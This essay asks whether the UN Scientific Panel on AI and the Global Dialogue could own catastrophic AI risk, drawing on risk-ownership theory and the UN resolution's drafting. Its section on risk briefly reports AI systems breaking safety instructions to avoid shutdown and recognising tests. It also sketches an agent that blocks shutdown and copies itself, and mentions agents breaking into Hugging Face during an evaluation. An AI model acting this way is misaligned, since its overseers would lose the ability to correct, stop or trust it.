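# The UN Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as Possible Owners of Catastrophic AI Risk

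## The two United Nations bodies and the question of who is responsible

The United Nations General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance (the Dialogue) on 26 August 2025 (resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). The Panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they write one report that summarizes existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They may inform policy choices but not recommend one. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI and hear the Panel present its report. The Assembly limited both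 bodies to non-military uses of AI.

Neither body can require anyone to do anything. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel says that the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy" and that the Dialogue is not a regulator either. Yet in their first report, the Panel's members wrote that the gap between what AI can do and what people can do to manage it "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". If they are right, someone ought to be responsible for preventing those outcomes, but it is not obvious who. The Panel and the Dialogue are candidates because they are the only standing UN bodies that all governments have set up specifically for AI.

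### How the bodies came about

The ideas for the Panel and the Dialogue both come from an earlier, temporary group, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023. The United Nations chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations and gave them twelve months. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), described a "global governance deficit". According to the report, governments, companies and international organisations had produced hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles, but none was both global in reach and comprehensive in coverage.

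Participation was uneven across seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN, ranging from the 2019 AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to the 2024 ministerial declaration of the Seoul AI summit. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African Group.

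The advisory body made seven recommendations, and the first two were a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. Its models for the panel included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation. The dialogue was to meet twice a year, and states could use it to voluntarily tell each other about AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The other five recommendations covered technical standards, training, funding, data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The body did not recommend an international agency with powers to verify and enforce, but its members were open to one if the risks became more acute.

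On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future. An annex, the Global Digital Compact, promised to set up both a panel and a dialogue. Governments then took most of a year to agree on terms. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, which produced a first paper in February 2025, a full draft in March and four revisions. CADE, a civil-society project that follows digital policy, traced the changes in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). The most contentious point was what the Dialogue should lead to. In the June draft it was to lead to a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and by July that had become a declaration. In the final text, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities. The Assembly also settled on one meeting a year, although the advisory body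 had wanted two. It then adopted the resolution without a vote.

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly voted on appointing the 40 people Guterres had recommended. He had opened a call for candidates in September 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The United States asked for the recorded vote and objected strongly to the Panel's creation, as Digital Watch reported in *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The appointments passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, regretted that a vote had been held.

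The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. It published its Preliminary Report on 1 July, less than four months later. The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

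The Panel's output so far is best judged as preliminary work. Its members had a few months to produce it, and they plan their first comprehensive report for 2027. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly has also scheduled a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact for its eighty-second session, which opens in 2027, and may then decide whether the two bodies continue and on what terms.

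### What the risk is

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that misuse or loss of control of AI causes very large-scale harm that may be irreversible. Most subjects on the agenda of the Panel and the Dialogue, such as jobs, languages, schooling and the position of poorer countries, have little to do with it. Many serious harms from AI, such as sexual deepfakes or chatbots that encourage a suicidal user, are also not catastrophic in this sense.

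Misuse means that a person sets out to do harm and AI makes the harm easier or larger. Software security offers the most concrete example. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that in spring 2026 the newest models found large numbers of previously unknown flaws in widely used programs within a few weeks of testing. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for exceptional security, and let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data. In another case, a model started from publicly known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, and produced working attacks that gave an ordinary user complete control of the system. The companies concerned restricted access to these models so that defenders could repair the flaws first. A criminal group that obtained a model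 with the same skill could use it to attack the systems that run hospitals, payments and the electricity supply in several countries at once. This is a projection, since the discoveries came from defensive work, but it would require no ability that the models had not already shown in testing.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm. The concern has grown with the spread of AI agents, which use tools such as web browsers and programming environments to plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Panel noted that AI systems in laboratory settings have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. An agent with both tendencies might behave well in every test, and its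 developer might then put it in charge of a large computer network. When staff later tried to switch it off, it could block them and keep copies of itself running elsewhere. The laboratory results do not establish that this will happen, but they remove one reason for assuming that it cannot. Bengio, one of the Panel's co-chairs, made a similarly limited claim in the press release from the United Nations (2026), saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether by itself or in the hands of malicious users.

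Experts do not agree on how severe a situation must be before the term "loss of control" applies. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, compares existing definitions. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models does not necessarily imply that the loss is permanent. A bill before the US Senate would extend the term to a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which would include many ordinary malfunctions.

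Their remedy was to treat loss of control as a matter of degree. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, one for severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and one for persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). From these they derived three broad classes, with boundaries that they describe as inexact:

- *Deviation*: some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain, and below the economic threshold that US authorities use to pick out events of national importance.
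- *Bounded loss of control*: great damage or suffering, which people can still contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control*: the most severe and permanent events, such as human extinction.

Responsibility means something different for each class. A company can usually deal with a deviation in its own product, apologise and pay for the damage. A bounded event may be too large for the company to handle and may spread over several countries before any government has understood it. After a strict event, nobody would be left to answer for it or to make others do so. Courts, insurance and public inquiries, the usual ways of holding someone to account for a disaster, would come too late, so responsibility for that risk can only mean responsibility for preventing it.

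Agents also make it harder to assign responsibility. After an act of misuse, the police can at least look for a culprit, but the Panel observed that an agent can cause loss and harm without any identifiable human in the loop. The Panel's members therefore want rules on liability and incident reporting that establish who had operational control.

### Why anyone is looking for an owner

In risk management, the owner of a risk is the person or body accountable for managing it and authorized to do so. Many people work on catastrophic AI risk, and the search for an owner starts with what each of them covers.

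The companies that train the most capable models can act soonest. Several have published commitments to test for dangerous abilities, and some have held back models that crossed a threshold. But the developers define those thresholds themselves, without standard evaluations or outside verification. The Panel noted that independent parties assess the safety of medicines and aircraft, whereas assurance for AI "largely depends on developer goodwill".

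Some governments have begun to legislate on loss of control, and Stix and colleagues list the main measures that mention it by name. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of frontier models to identify, respond to and report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control. The EU's code of practice treats it as a systemic risk that the companies it covers must assess and mitigate. These measures place real duties on named parties, but the duties apply only within each jurisdiction and cover only a company's own models. A developer can meet all of them and still have no responsibility for what a competitor abroad releases.

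The Panel also named other forums: the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley in Britain in 2023, the OECD's partnership on AI, a network of national AI safety institutes, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and several standards organisations and conferences. It judged each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The first Dialogue was one of several AI meetings that summer, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* suggests. Scientific assessment is also split between bodies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI with over 100 experts, under a mandate from the countries that had met at Bletchley, not from the UN. Bengio leads that assessment and also co-chairs the UN Panel.

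None of these is responsible for preventing a catastrophe worldwide. The advisory body similarly said in 2024 that many UN entities touch on AI but none deals with it comprehensively, because their mandates are specific. Two years later, the Panel still found no unified mechanism for managing the risk across jurisdictions.

A serious argument against the need for a worldwide owner is that the United States and China could in principle do most of the work of overseeing the few companies that matter. By the estimate that the Panel used, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters and China has 15 per cent, and any proposal that ignores this concentration of power will fail. But relying on two governments would leave most states dependent on systems they can neither build nor inspect, though their citizens would suffer from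 a catastrophe as much as anyone's. The two governments would also find the task hard, because each has reason to fear that restraint will hand the lead to the other. Open-weight models, which anyone may download and alter, add a practical problem, because neither the developer nor its government can recall a model once it is published, so a decision taken in one country affects all the others.

### Could it be the Panel and the Dialogue?

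One answer is that universal bodies could take on the task over time. The Dialogue is open to every government, including the 118 that had no part in the earlier initiatives, and the United Nations presents it as the first time that "every country has a seat at the table". The Panel, which the UN describes as an "early-warning system", has a standing mandate, whereas other assessments depend on a summit's renewal or a sponsor's interest. Its findings go to all member states at the same time, which matters when a handful of companies otherwise hold most of the information. By the 2027 review, governments may have come to trust a common body of evidence, and might then give these two institutions, or a stronger one beside them, more to do. On this view, the two bodies' lack of power in 2026 is a stage in their development, and it is unreasonable to expect more when they are barely a year old.

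The opposing answer is that a body which can assess and convene but cannot act leaves no one in particular responsible. The experts have done their duty once they publish, as have the diplomats once they have met and the two Co-Chairs have drafted a summary. If a frontier developer then goes ahead with a dangerous system, neither group has failed at anything it agreed to do. At the launch of the Preliminary Report, Guterres told governments not to wait, and UN News' *'The science is here'* quotes him as adding that what the world does with the science is "now up to all of us". A critic would say that "all of us" makes no one in particular accountable. A harsher charge is that the two bodies do damage, because a government or company that would otherwise feel obliged to act can say that the UN is already dealing with the risk.

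These answers differ less about the present than they seem to, since hardly anyone claims that the Panel or the Dialogue can stop a company from training a model today. The dispute is over whether shared evidence and regular meetings tend to produce an authority that can, and whether they would do so soon enough. According to the Panel, AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it.

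## What it means to own a risk

Whether the Panel or the Dialogue could own catastrophic AI risk depends on what a risk owner must have. The term comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes voluntary standards for businesses and governments. Its current risk-management vocabulary, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". The older definition in ISO Guide 73 (2009), quoted in the drilling-industry IADC Lexicon's entry *Risk Owner*, is the same except that it says "a risk" instead of "risk". *Risk Ownership for Natural Hazards* (Young and Jones, 2017) attributes a longer version to ISO 31000, the guidelines that accompany the vocabulary, in which the owner "has been given authority to manage a particular risk" and is accountable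 for doing so.

Both versions combine authority, the power to make decisions about the risk, with accountability, the obligation to justify those decisions to someone else. Often a person has only one of these. Without accountability, a decision-maker can gamble with other people's safety and never have to explain why. A person who is accountable but has no authority takes the blame for decisions they had no power to make.

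The longer version is also harder to apply to the world as a whole, because someone must have given the owner that authority. In a company the board can do this, but ISO wrote its vocabulary for "risks faced by organizations", and the world is not an organization and has no board. Young and Jones had already extended the term to a whole society by asking who owns the risk of fire, flood and heatwave. They asked because a risk that nobody owns is very probably not being managed, and the same reasoning applies to AI.

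The owner of a risk decides what to do about it. People often confuse this with causing the risk, knowing about it, suffering from it or taking the blame for it. A farmer who drains a marsh makes floods more likely in the town downstream, but that does not put him in charge of the town's defences. A scientist who has studied the river for thirty years may understand the danger better than anyone but have no right to close a street. In ISO's vocabulary, her work is risk assessment, which means finding, analysing and evaluating risks. The owner's work is risk treatment, which means changing them, for example by stopping a dangerous activity or by making an accident less likely or less harmful. Treatment also includes an informed decision to live with the risk, so an owner has to decide how much of a danger to accept but does not have to eliminate it.

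It is harder to decide whether the people who would suffer own the risk, since a householder owns the house that a flood may ruin and can take some precautions. Young and Jones, in *Owning the future*, distinguish the owner of an asset from the designated manager of a risk to it. In 2015 they held four workshops at which 118 people, mostly from government, business and non-profit bodies, assigned owners in imagined disasters. Participants gave the public sector 53 per cent of the ownership of things at risk, but 73 per cent of the ownership of the resulting risks and consequences. These figures record opinions, not legal duties, but the participants evidently did not think that whoever stands to lose something must also manage the danger to it. Nearly everyone stands to lose from catastrophic AI risk, and hardly anyone can do much about it as a private individual.

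Blame comes after a disaster, and it may fall on someone who was never in charge of the risk. Accepting blame can also be a formality. The political theorist Dennis Thompson observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that leaders who publicly "take responsibility" for a disaster usually suffer few consequences, and that people often then stop looking for others who contributed.

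### Five conditions of ownership

To manage a risk in practice, an owner needs a mandate that covers it, information about it, authority to act or to require others to act, resources, and accountability for failure. ISO's definition includes authority and accountability, and the other three make it possible to use them.

A mandate determines whether managing a risk is part of a body's job. This matters because managing a risk usually burdens someone else. CoastAdapt, an Australian guide to coastal climate risks, gives the example of a council that closes a road or bridge to manage flooding, which disrupts the businesses and households that rely on it. The council may do this because protecting people from floods is part of its job, while a neighbour may not, even with the equipment to do it. A capable body with no mandate can also stop helping whenever it likes, because it has no duty to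 continue.

A mandate that covers a risk can also fail because it includes a competing aim. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. The main US agency that regulated such drilling was also responsible for promoting it. According to Thompson, promotion would probably have overshadowed safety even without the agency's long-standing corruption.

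Information includes both access to the facts and the competence to judge them. An owner who lacks it cannot see a danger growing, and one who learns about the danger only from the party creating it will hear what suits that party. Thompson (2017) pointed out in *Designing Responsibility* that independence and knowledge are hard to combine, because overseers learn most from insiders but become less independent the more they rely on them. An uninformed owner still owns the risk in name and can plead ignorance, but Thompson would reject that plea from an executive who should have known that the kind of mistake that occurred was likely.

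Authority separates an owner from an adviser. In the Australian Department of Finance's *RMG 211*, a guide to risk management for public bodies, the person or board at the top is ultimately responsible for the system of risk management and decides how much risk to accept. The chief risk officer looks after the framework and advises. The officer may know more about a risk than anyone else in the agency, but the head of the agency can ignore the advice and go ahead with the project. Authority can also be indirect, as when an owner cannot do something personally but can order someone else to do it. A body with neither direct nor indirect authority still has influence, possibly a lot, but only while others choose to listen.

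Resources are the money, staff, equipment and time needed to use the authority. Young and Jones asked their participants "Who pays?" as well as who was responsible and who was accountable, and found the three questions useful but contentious. An owner without resources has only a formal duty. Young and Jones explain that when an event exceeds what the first owner can handle, the risk passes to another, either by prior arrangement or by default. A party that becomes the owner by default may not learn of the job until the emergency has begun.

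Answerability means that someone can demand an explanation from the owner and penalise neglect. This gives the owner a reason to act while action is expensive and the danger still looks remote. Without it, prevention depends on the conscience of whoever holds the power. Thompson criticised the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately assigning no individual blame. The commission attributed the disaster to general causes such as a "failure of imagination", which left reformers unable to tell whose job to redesign. Where the harm would be irreversible, the owner has to answer for lapses in precaution before it occurs, such as a skipped inspection or an unrehearsed evacuation plan.

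### Who owns the flood?

Suppose heavy rain is approaching a town below a dam. A weather service forecasts the flood, a company operates the dam's gates, and the mayor can order an evacuation.

| Condition | Weather service | Dam operator | Mayor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Forecasting | Running the dam safely | Protecting residents |
| Information | Rainfall and river levels to come | Water behind the dam, plans for the gates | Whatever the other two pass on |
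| Authority | None over water or people | The gates | Evacuation |
| Resources | Instruments and forecasters | Engineers and machinery | Police, buses and shelters |
| Answerability | For the quality of forecasts | For keeping to its licence | To voters and any later inquiry |

None of the three owns the whole flood risk. The weather service knows about the danger first but can neither hold back water nor move people. The operator can make a flood smaller by releasing water early, but it would lose water it could have used to generate electricity for sale, and its licence may not mention the town. The mayor comes closest to owning the risk, because she has a mandate to protect residents, has the means to move them and answers to voters. But she can only reduce the harm a flood does, not its likelihood, and she will act too late unless someone tells her about the forecast. She owns the risk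 to residents' lives, to the extent that evacuation can reduce it, and the operator owns the risk of mishandling the gates. Nobody owns the choice between their interests, such as whether to flood farmland tonight to spare the town tomorrow.

Suppose a new law requires the weather service to notify the mayor as soon as the predicted river level passes a fixed mark. The mayor must then decide within two hours whether to evacuate, and publish her reasons. The weather service still does not own the flood risk, because it has gained no power over water or people, but it does own the warning and is accountable if the warning is late. The law changes the mayor's position more, because she can no longer wait and say afterwards that nobody had told her. She is now accountable for any decision to leave people in their homes.

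A stricter law could make evacuation automatic once the forecast passes the mark. Most of the mayor's authority would then move to the forecasters and to whoever chose the mark. Forecasters who knew that their forecast could trigger an evacuation would have a motive to lower it for fear of a false alarm or raise it for fear of drownings. To own the evacuation properly, the weather service would also need a mandate to weigh the harms of evacuating and someone to hold it accountable for unnecessary evacuations.

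Neither law covers the gates. The operator and the mayor could each do what the rules require, and the operator might still release water, as its licence allows, while the mayor's buses are crossing the bridge below the dam.

### Responsibility before and after the event

A law that requires a mayor to prepare for a flood creates what philosophers call forward-looking responsibility. *Institutionally Divided Moral Responsibility* (1999) gives the example of being responsible for watching one's nieces while they swim. Backward-looking responsibility concerns an event that has already happened. *Responsibility beyond control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) distinguishes three forms of it: a person may have to account for what happened, deserve blame for it, or have to put it right. These forms require different degrees of control. It is fair to blame people only for things within their control,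 but a reasonable suspicion that they had control is enough to demand an explanation.

Ownership is mainly forward-looking. Van de Poel and Sand start from a test by the philosopher Robert Goodin, who holds that being responsible for a result means seeing to it that the result comes about. The responsible person must make sure that a process is in place to produce the result, check from time to time that it still works, and change or replace it if it seems unlikely to succeed. Their example is the director of a transport company, who has to hire qualified drivers, buy safe vehicles and have mechanics inspect them. If she does all this and a storm still kills passengers, she has not failed in her responsibility. By the same test, a careless director has failed even if her buses never crash.

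For this reason, van de Poel and Sand require only that the responsible person can secure the result under normal circumstances. This condition suits buses better than it suits dams or AI. Anyone who protects a town from floods has to plan for extreme storms, and an owner who could handle only ordinary rain would own very little of the risk.

They also argue that people can reasonably take on a responsibility before they can fulfil it. A resident who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood cannot install speed bumps, and it would be unfair of others to hold her responsible for road safety. Yet she may take responsibility for it herself, organize her neighbours and run for the city council. This is reasonable if she can expect to gain the necessary control soon. The argument lends some support to the hope that the Panel and the Dialogue could grow into a larger role. It also implies a demanding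 standard for them, because whoever takes on responsibility in this way must then work to acquire the control rather than wait for others to offer it.

Both kinds of responsibility are harder to assign when many people are involved. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought that blaming whoever was at the top, or the organization as a whole, distorted the idea of responsibility. He later explained that if only the organization is responsible, its members are either all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each did. He preferred to ask whether a particular person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person acted knowingly and freely.

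Thompson rejects the excuse, common in organizations, that someone else would have done the same thing, because if it works for one person it works for everyone, and then nobody is responsible. Van de Poel and Sand describe a similar case in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of a chemical into a lake. Any two doses are enough to poison it, so each person can truthfully say that his own made no difference. Van de Poel and Sand still consider all three responsible, since each dose would have mattered if only one of the others had gone in. A company relies on the same excuse when it releases a dangerous AI model on the grounds that a rival would soon have released a similar one.

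Later philosophers have defined the problem more narrowly. *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) describes it as a gap in the distribution of responsibility, using climate change as an example. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a later book by van de Poel and others discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reserves the term for cases in which a group is responsible for an outcome but no individual in it is. The unowned choice between farmland and town is a gap of this kind. Whether such gaps also make people less willing to act is a separate question.

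After a failure, Thompson would give named people the job of overseeing how an organization works and correcting its faults, so that everyone will know whom to blame if they neglect that job. He admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more hands, but their duties would be more precise.

### Dividing ownership by function

On a rival view, a large risk should not have a single owner, because no one body can know and do everything the risk demands. An assessor should own the warning, and another body should own the response. Forecasting a flood and evacuating a town take different skills, so a weather service has not failed just because it cannot carry out an evacuation. If it had to pay for evacuations, it would also be tempted to understate the danger. The US government reasoned similarly after Deepwater Horizon, when it split the agency overseeing offshore drilling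 into three parts to separate its conflicting tasks.

A narrow function can also matter. Before the financial crisis of 2007, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and an agency that gave low ratings lost business. Thompson describes a proposal for an independent board that would choose which agency rated each new bond, based on past performance, so that banks could no longer choose for themselves. The board would not issue or review ratings. The Senate adopted the idea, but Congress left it out of the final law.

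In practice, shared responsibility has often worked less well. The UN's 2015 framework for reducing disaster risk gives states the overall responsibility but asks them to share it with others, and Australian governments have written the same principle into their bushfire policies. Natural Hazards Research Australia's *What does “shared responsibility” for bushfire risk management mean?* (2026) reports on a survey of 64 people from government agencies, conservation bodies and community groups, and describes a gap between awareness and action. A participant in the project's forum recounted how a local council committed itself to clearing flammable vegetation with residents and later quietly dropped the project. The report suggests that apparent indifference often comes from legal limits on what councils may do and from systems that punish failure, which make it safer to do nothing than to try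 something and be blamed. Where sharing did work, people often credited personal relationships.

That survey is small, but Young and Jones's workshops support the same conclusion. Participants assigned ownership 621 times for 330 things they valued, but only 172 times for the 403 risks and consequences they listed. Some of that difference may reflect how the exercises were run, but Young and Jones also found that much of the work of disaster preparation and recovery depended on goodwill.

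For a division to work, each function needs a holder whom others can name: a particular office with a person in it. "Government" or "the international community" is too vague. Someone also has to settle what falls between the functions. Several agencies oversaw the drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, but none had overall authority. Thompson does not always want a higher authority for this, because that authority would itself need an overseer, and so on without end. He thinks that rules can often settle these matters if they require regular joint meetings and state which body prevails in a conflict. Courts can settle them too. *Institutionally Divided Moral Responsibility* mentions the US Supreme Court's part in deciding how far parents control their children's religious upbringing when this conflicts with the public interest in raising just citizens.

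Whoever holds a warning also needs a duty to deliver it to a particular recipient, in time and in a usable form. Publishing it is not enough, because the mayor may be asleep when a forecast goes up on a website. Goodin's test requires forecasters who are responsible for warning her to check that the message arrived. The warning must also be specific enough to act on, since a prediction of "some flooding" could be accurate without helping her decide whether to send the buses.

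Finally, the recipient of a warning must have a duty to respond, though not necessarily to obey. The mayor may have good reason to keep people at home, for instance if the roads are more dangerous than the upper floors of their houses. But she has to decide by a deadline, explain her decision and answer for it later. If she is free to ignore the forecast, no one owns the flood risk, even if someone owns the warning. A legislature can impose these duties on a mayor or a dam operator without their consent. States generally take on such duties only by consent, so an international assessor can warn governments but cannot impose a duty to respond.

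## What the Panel may assess, and with what means

An assessor that cannot make anyone respond can still own its warnings, if warning is its job and it has the means to do it. In the first paragraph of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly gave the Panel the job of synthesizing existing research to "promote scientific understanding". The members therefore assess other people's findings and do not run their own experiments.

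The resolution uses the word "risks" once, between "opportunities" and "impacts" in the list of what the Panel assesses, and never uses the word "catastrophic". The Panel may assess catastrophic AI risk because it is one of the risks of AI, but the Assembly did not tell it to. A report that covered only job losses and biased software as risks would meet the resolution's terms.

The present members have given catastrophic risk a prominent place, which some critics think they have not justified. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, noted that the Panel's priorities mirror the research interests of some of its best-known members. Dignum had sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, so she was not writing as an opponent of the idea. They did not doubt the members' integrity, but without a published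 method for ranking topics, readers cannot tell whether the priorities reflect considered judgement or just who happens to be on the Panel. The emphasis also depends on 40 people whose terms end in February 2029, according to Digital Watch, and their successors could drop it.

### Reports, briefs and updates

The Panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In practice, informing a policy choice is hard to separate from recommending one. In its preliminary report, the Panel called a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", which is close to a recommendation.

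The members may also publish thematic briefs whenever they think it necessary, and this is their only quick instrument. In July 2026 they listed possible subjects that included the environment, child safety and financial markets, but the first brief dealt with a more urgent one, AI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The Panel released the brief on 21 September as an "advance unedited version", according to the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The hack took place between May and July, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, so the Panel published its assessment within about two months instead of waiting for the annual report in May 2027.

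Briefs are quicker to produce than annual reports, but they receive less scientific scrutiny, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI.

The Panel also updates the General Assembly up to twice a year, in a session at which member states give the Co-Chairs their views. The Assembly set no minimum number of updates and provided no procedure for an urgent warning between sessions. It asked for very little follow-up. Participants in the Dialogue hear the annual report, and the Assembly encouraged UN agencies to consider the Panel's work when they help countries build their own AI skills and institutions, but nobody is required to respond when the Panel reports a danger.

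### Choosing the members

Anyone outside the UN's own staff could apply. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* gave applicants until 31 October 2025 to fill in a form in English and send a CV of up to three pages. The position is unpaid. Guterres drew up the list of 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. He had to look for outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and of men and women. He also had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees.

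No more than two of the Panel's 40 members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. The nationality limit stops the two leading AI powers, China and the United States, from filling the Panel with their many experts.

The limit on affiliation does less, because it applies to each employer and not to the industry as a whole. Oweke counted four members, out of 40, whose main job is at a large US technology company. Joëlle Barral, for example, is an executive at Google DeepMind (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*). Such members are useful because private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, by the figure the Panel used, and a panel without anyone from industry would know less about how companies build them. But their employers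 have a direct interest in what the Panel concludes.

Disclosure is supposed to deal with this. Candidates had to declare every financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. But the Assembly did not require anyone to publish the declarations, and it did not specify what should happen when a member has a conflict. Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the preliminary report. They compared this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' forms in a searchable database, and with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where a standing committee reviews confidential forms. They added that missing declarations are not evidence that industry has captured the Panel.

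Governments could also put pressure on the Panel's members. When the Assembly appointed them, Ukraine said that an expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest. All 40 members have the legal status of UN "experts on mission" and have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

### Money and staff

The Assembly gave the Panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to arrange a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, provided these are public.

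At the end of the preliminary report, the secretariat thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. It acknowledges that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. Tucker and colleagues objected that the report names the donors but gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. They would prefer a pooled fund, so that nobody could link one government's money to a particular output. A donor who disliked a report could give nothing the following year, without needing to censor it.

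The same page lists 21 people in the secretariat. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, coordinates it. Three people from the United Nations University edit and help with drafting, and nine rapporteurs come from other parts of the UN, such as its telecommunications agency and human rights office. The rest handle coordination, communications, logistics and fundraising. Nobody on the list has the job of testing AI systems.

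Governments wanted this staff to serve the Panel without steering it. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and that member states feared an agency would give the Panel self-serving advice. They did not want to leave the secretariat to Gill's office alone, so the Assembly told the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system. Gill's office still coordinates the work. The United Nations states that the secretariat does not direct the science and that nobody in the UN reviews or approves the findings. The editors from the United Nations University answer to the Panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters. Tucker and colleagues still want a firewall because Gill's office has its own policy mandate.

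Members' time may be the Panel's biggest constraint. They are unpaid and live on several continents, and to produce the preliminary report they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 by video. They also have to write their own rules of procedure, whereas in the IPCC the member states decide such rules. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and settled for a vague resolution, so the Co-Chairs and up to three Vice-Chairs must decide how members choose evidence, review drafts and settle disagreements.

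### What negotiators changed in the drafts

The last three drafts of the resolution and the adopted text differ in ways that show what governments cared about.

| Subject | Second revision | Third revision (June 2025) | Fourth revision (July 2025) | Adopted text (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments | "Scientific" | "Evidence-based scientific" | As in June | As in June |
| Updates to the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
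| Working groups and outside experts | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
| Maximum number of members | No limit by group | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Governments' nominations | Due consideration | Due consideration | Not mentioned | Due consideration |
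| Military AI | Mentioned only in describing the Global Digital Compact | Outside the resolution | Outside the Panel's activities too | Outside the Panel's activities too |
| Donations | Voluntary | Voluntary and public | Voluntary and public | Voluntary and public |
| The 2027 review | "Shall" review the Panel | "May" decide whether its terms continue | As in June | As in June |

Most of the changes strengthened the Panel's independence. In the second revision, the UN General Assembly only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest, but by June the draft text required them to. The later wording is narrower in one respect, because it refers simply to all conflicts, while the second revision covered "actual, potential and perceived" ones. A strict reader could argue that a perceived conflict, such as a former employer's goodwill, no longer counts.

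The June draft before the UN General Assembly allowed the Panel at most two members of the same nationality. In July the negotiators replaced this limit with one of two members per affiliation and removed the reference to governments' nominations. These changes would have made the Panel more independent of states but less balanced between them. In August the negotiators included both limits and restored the reference to nominations.

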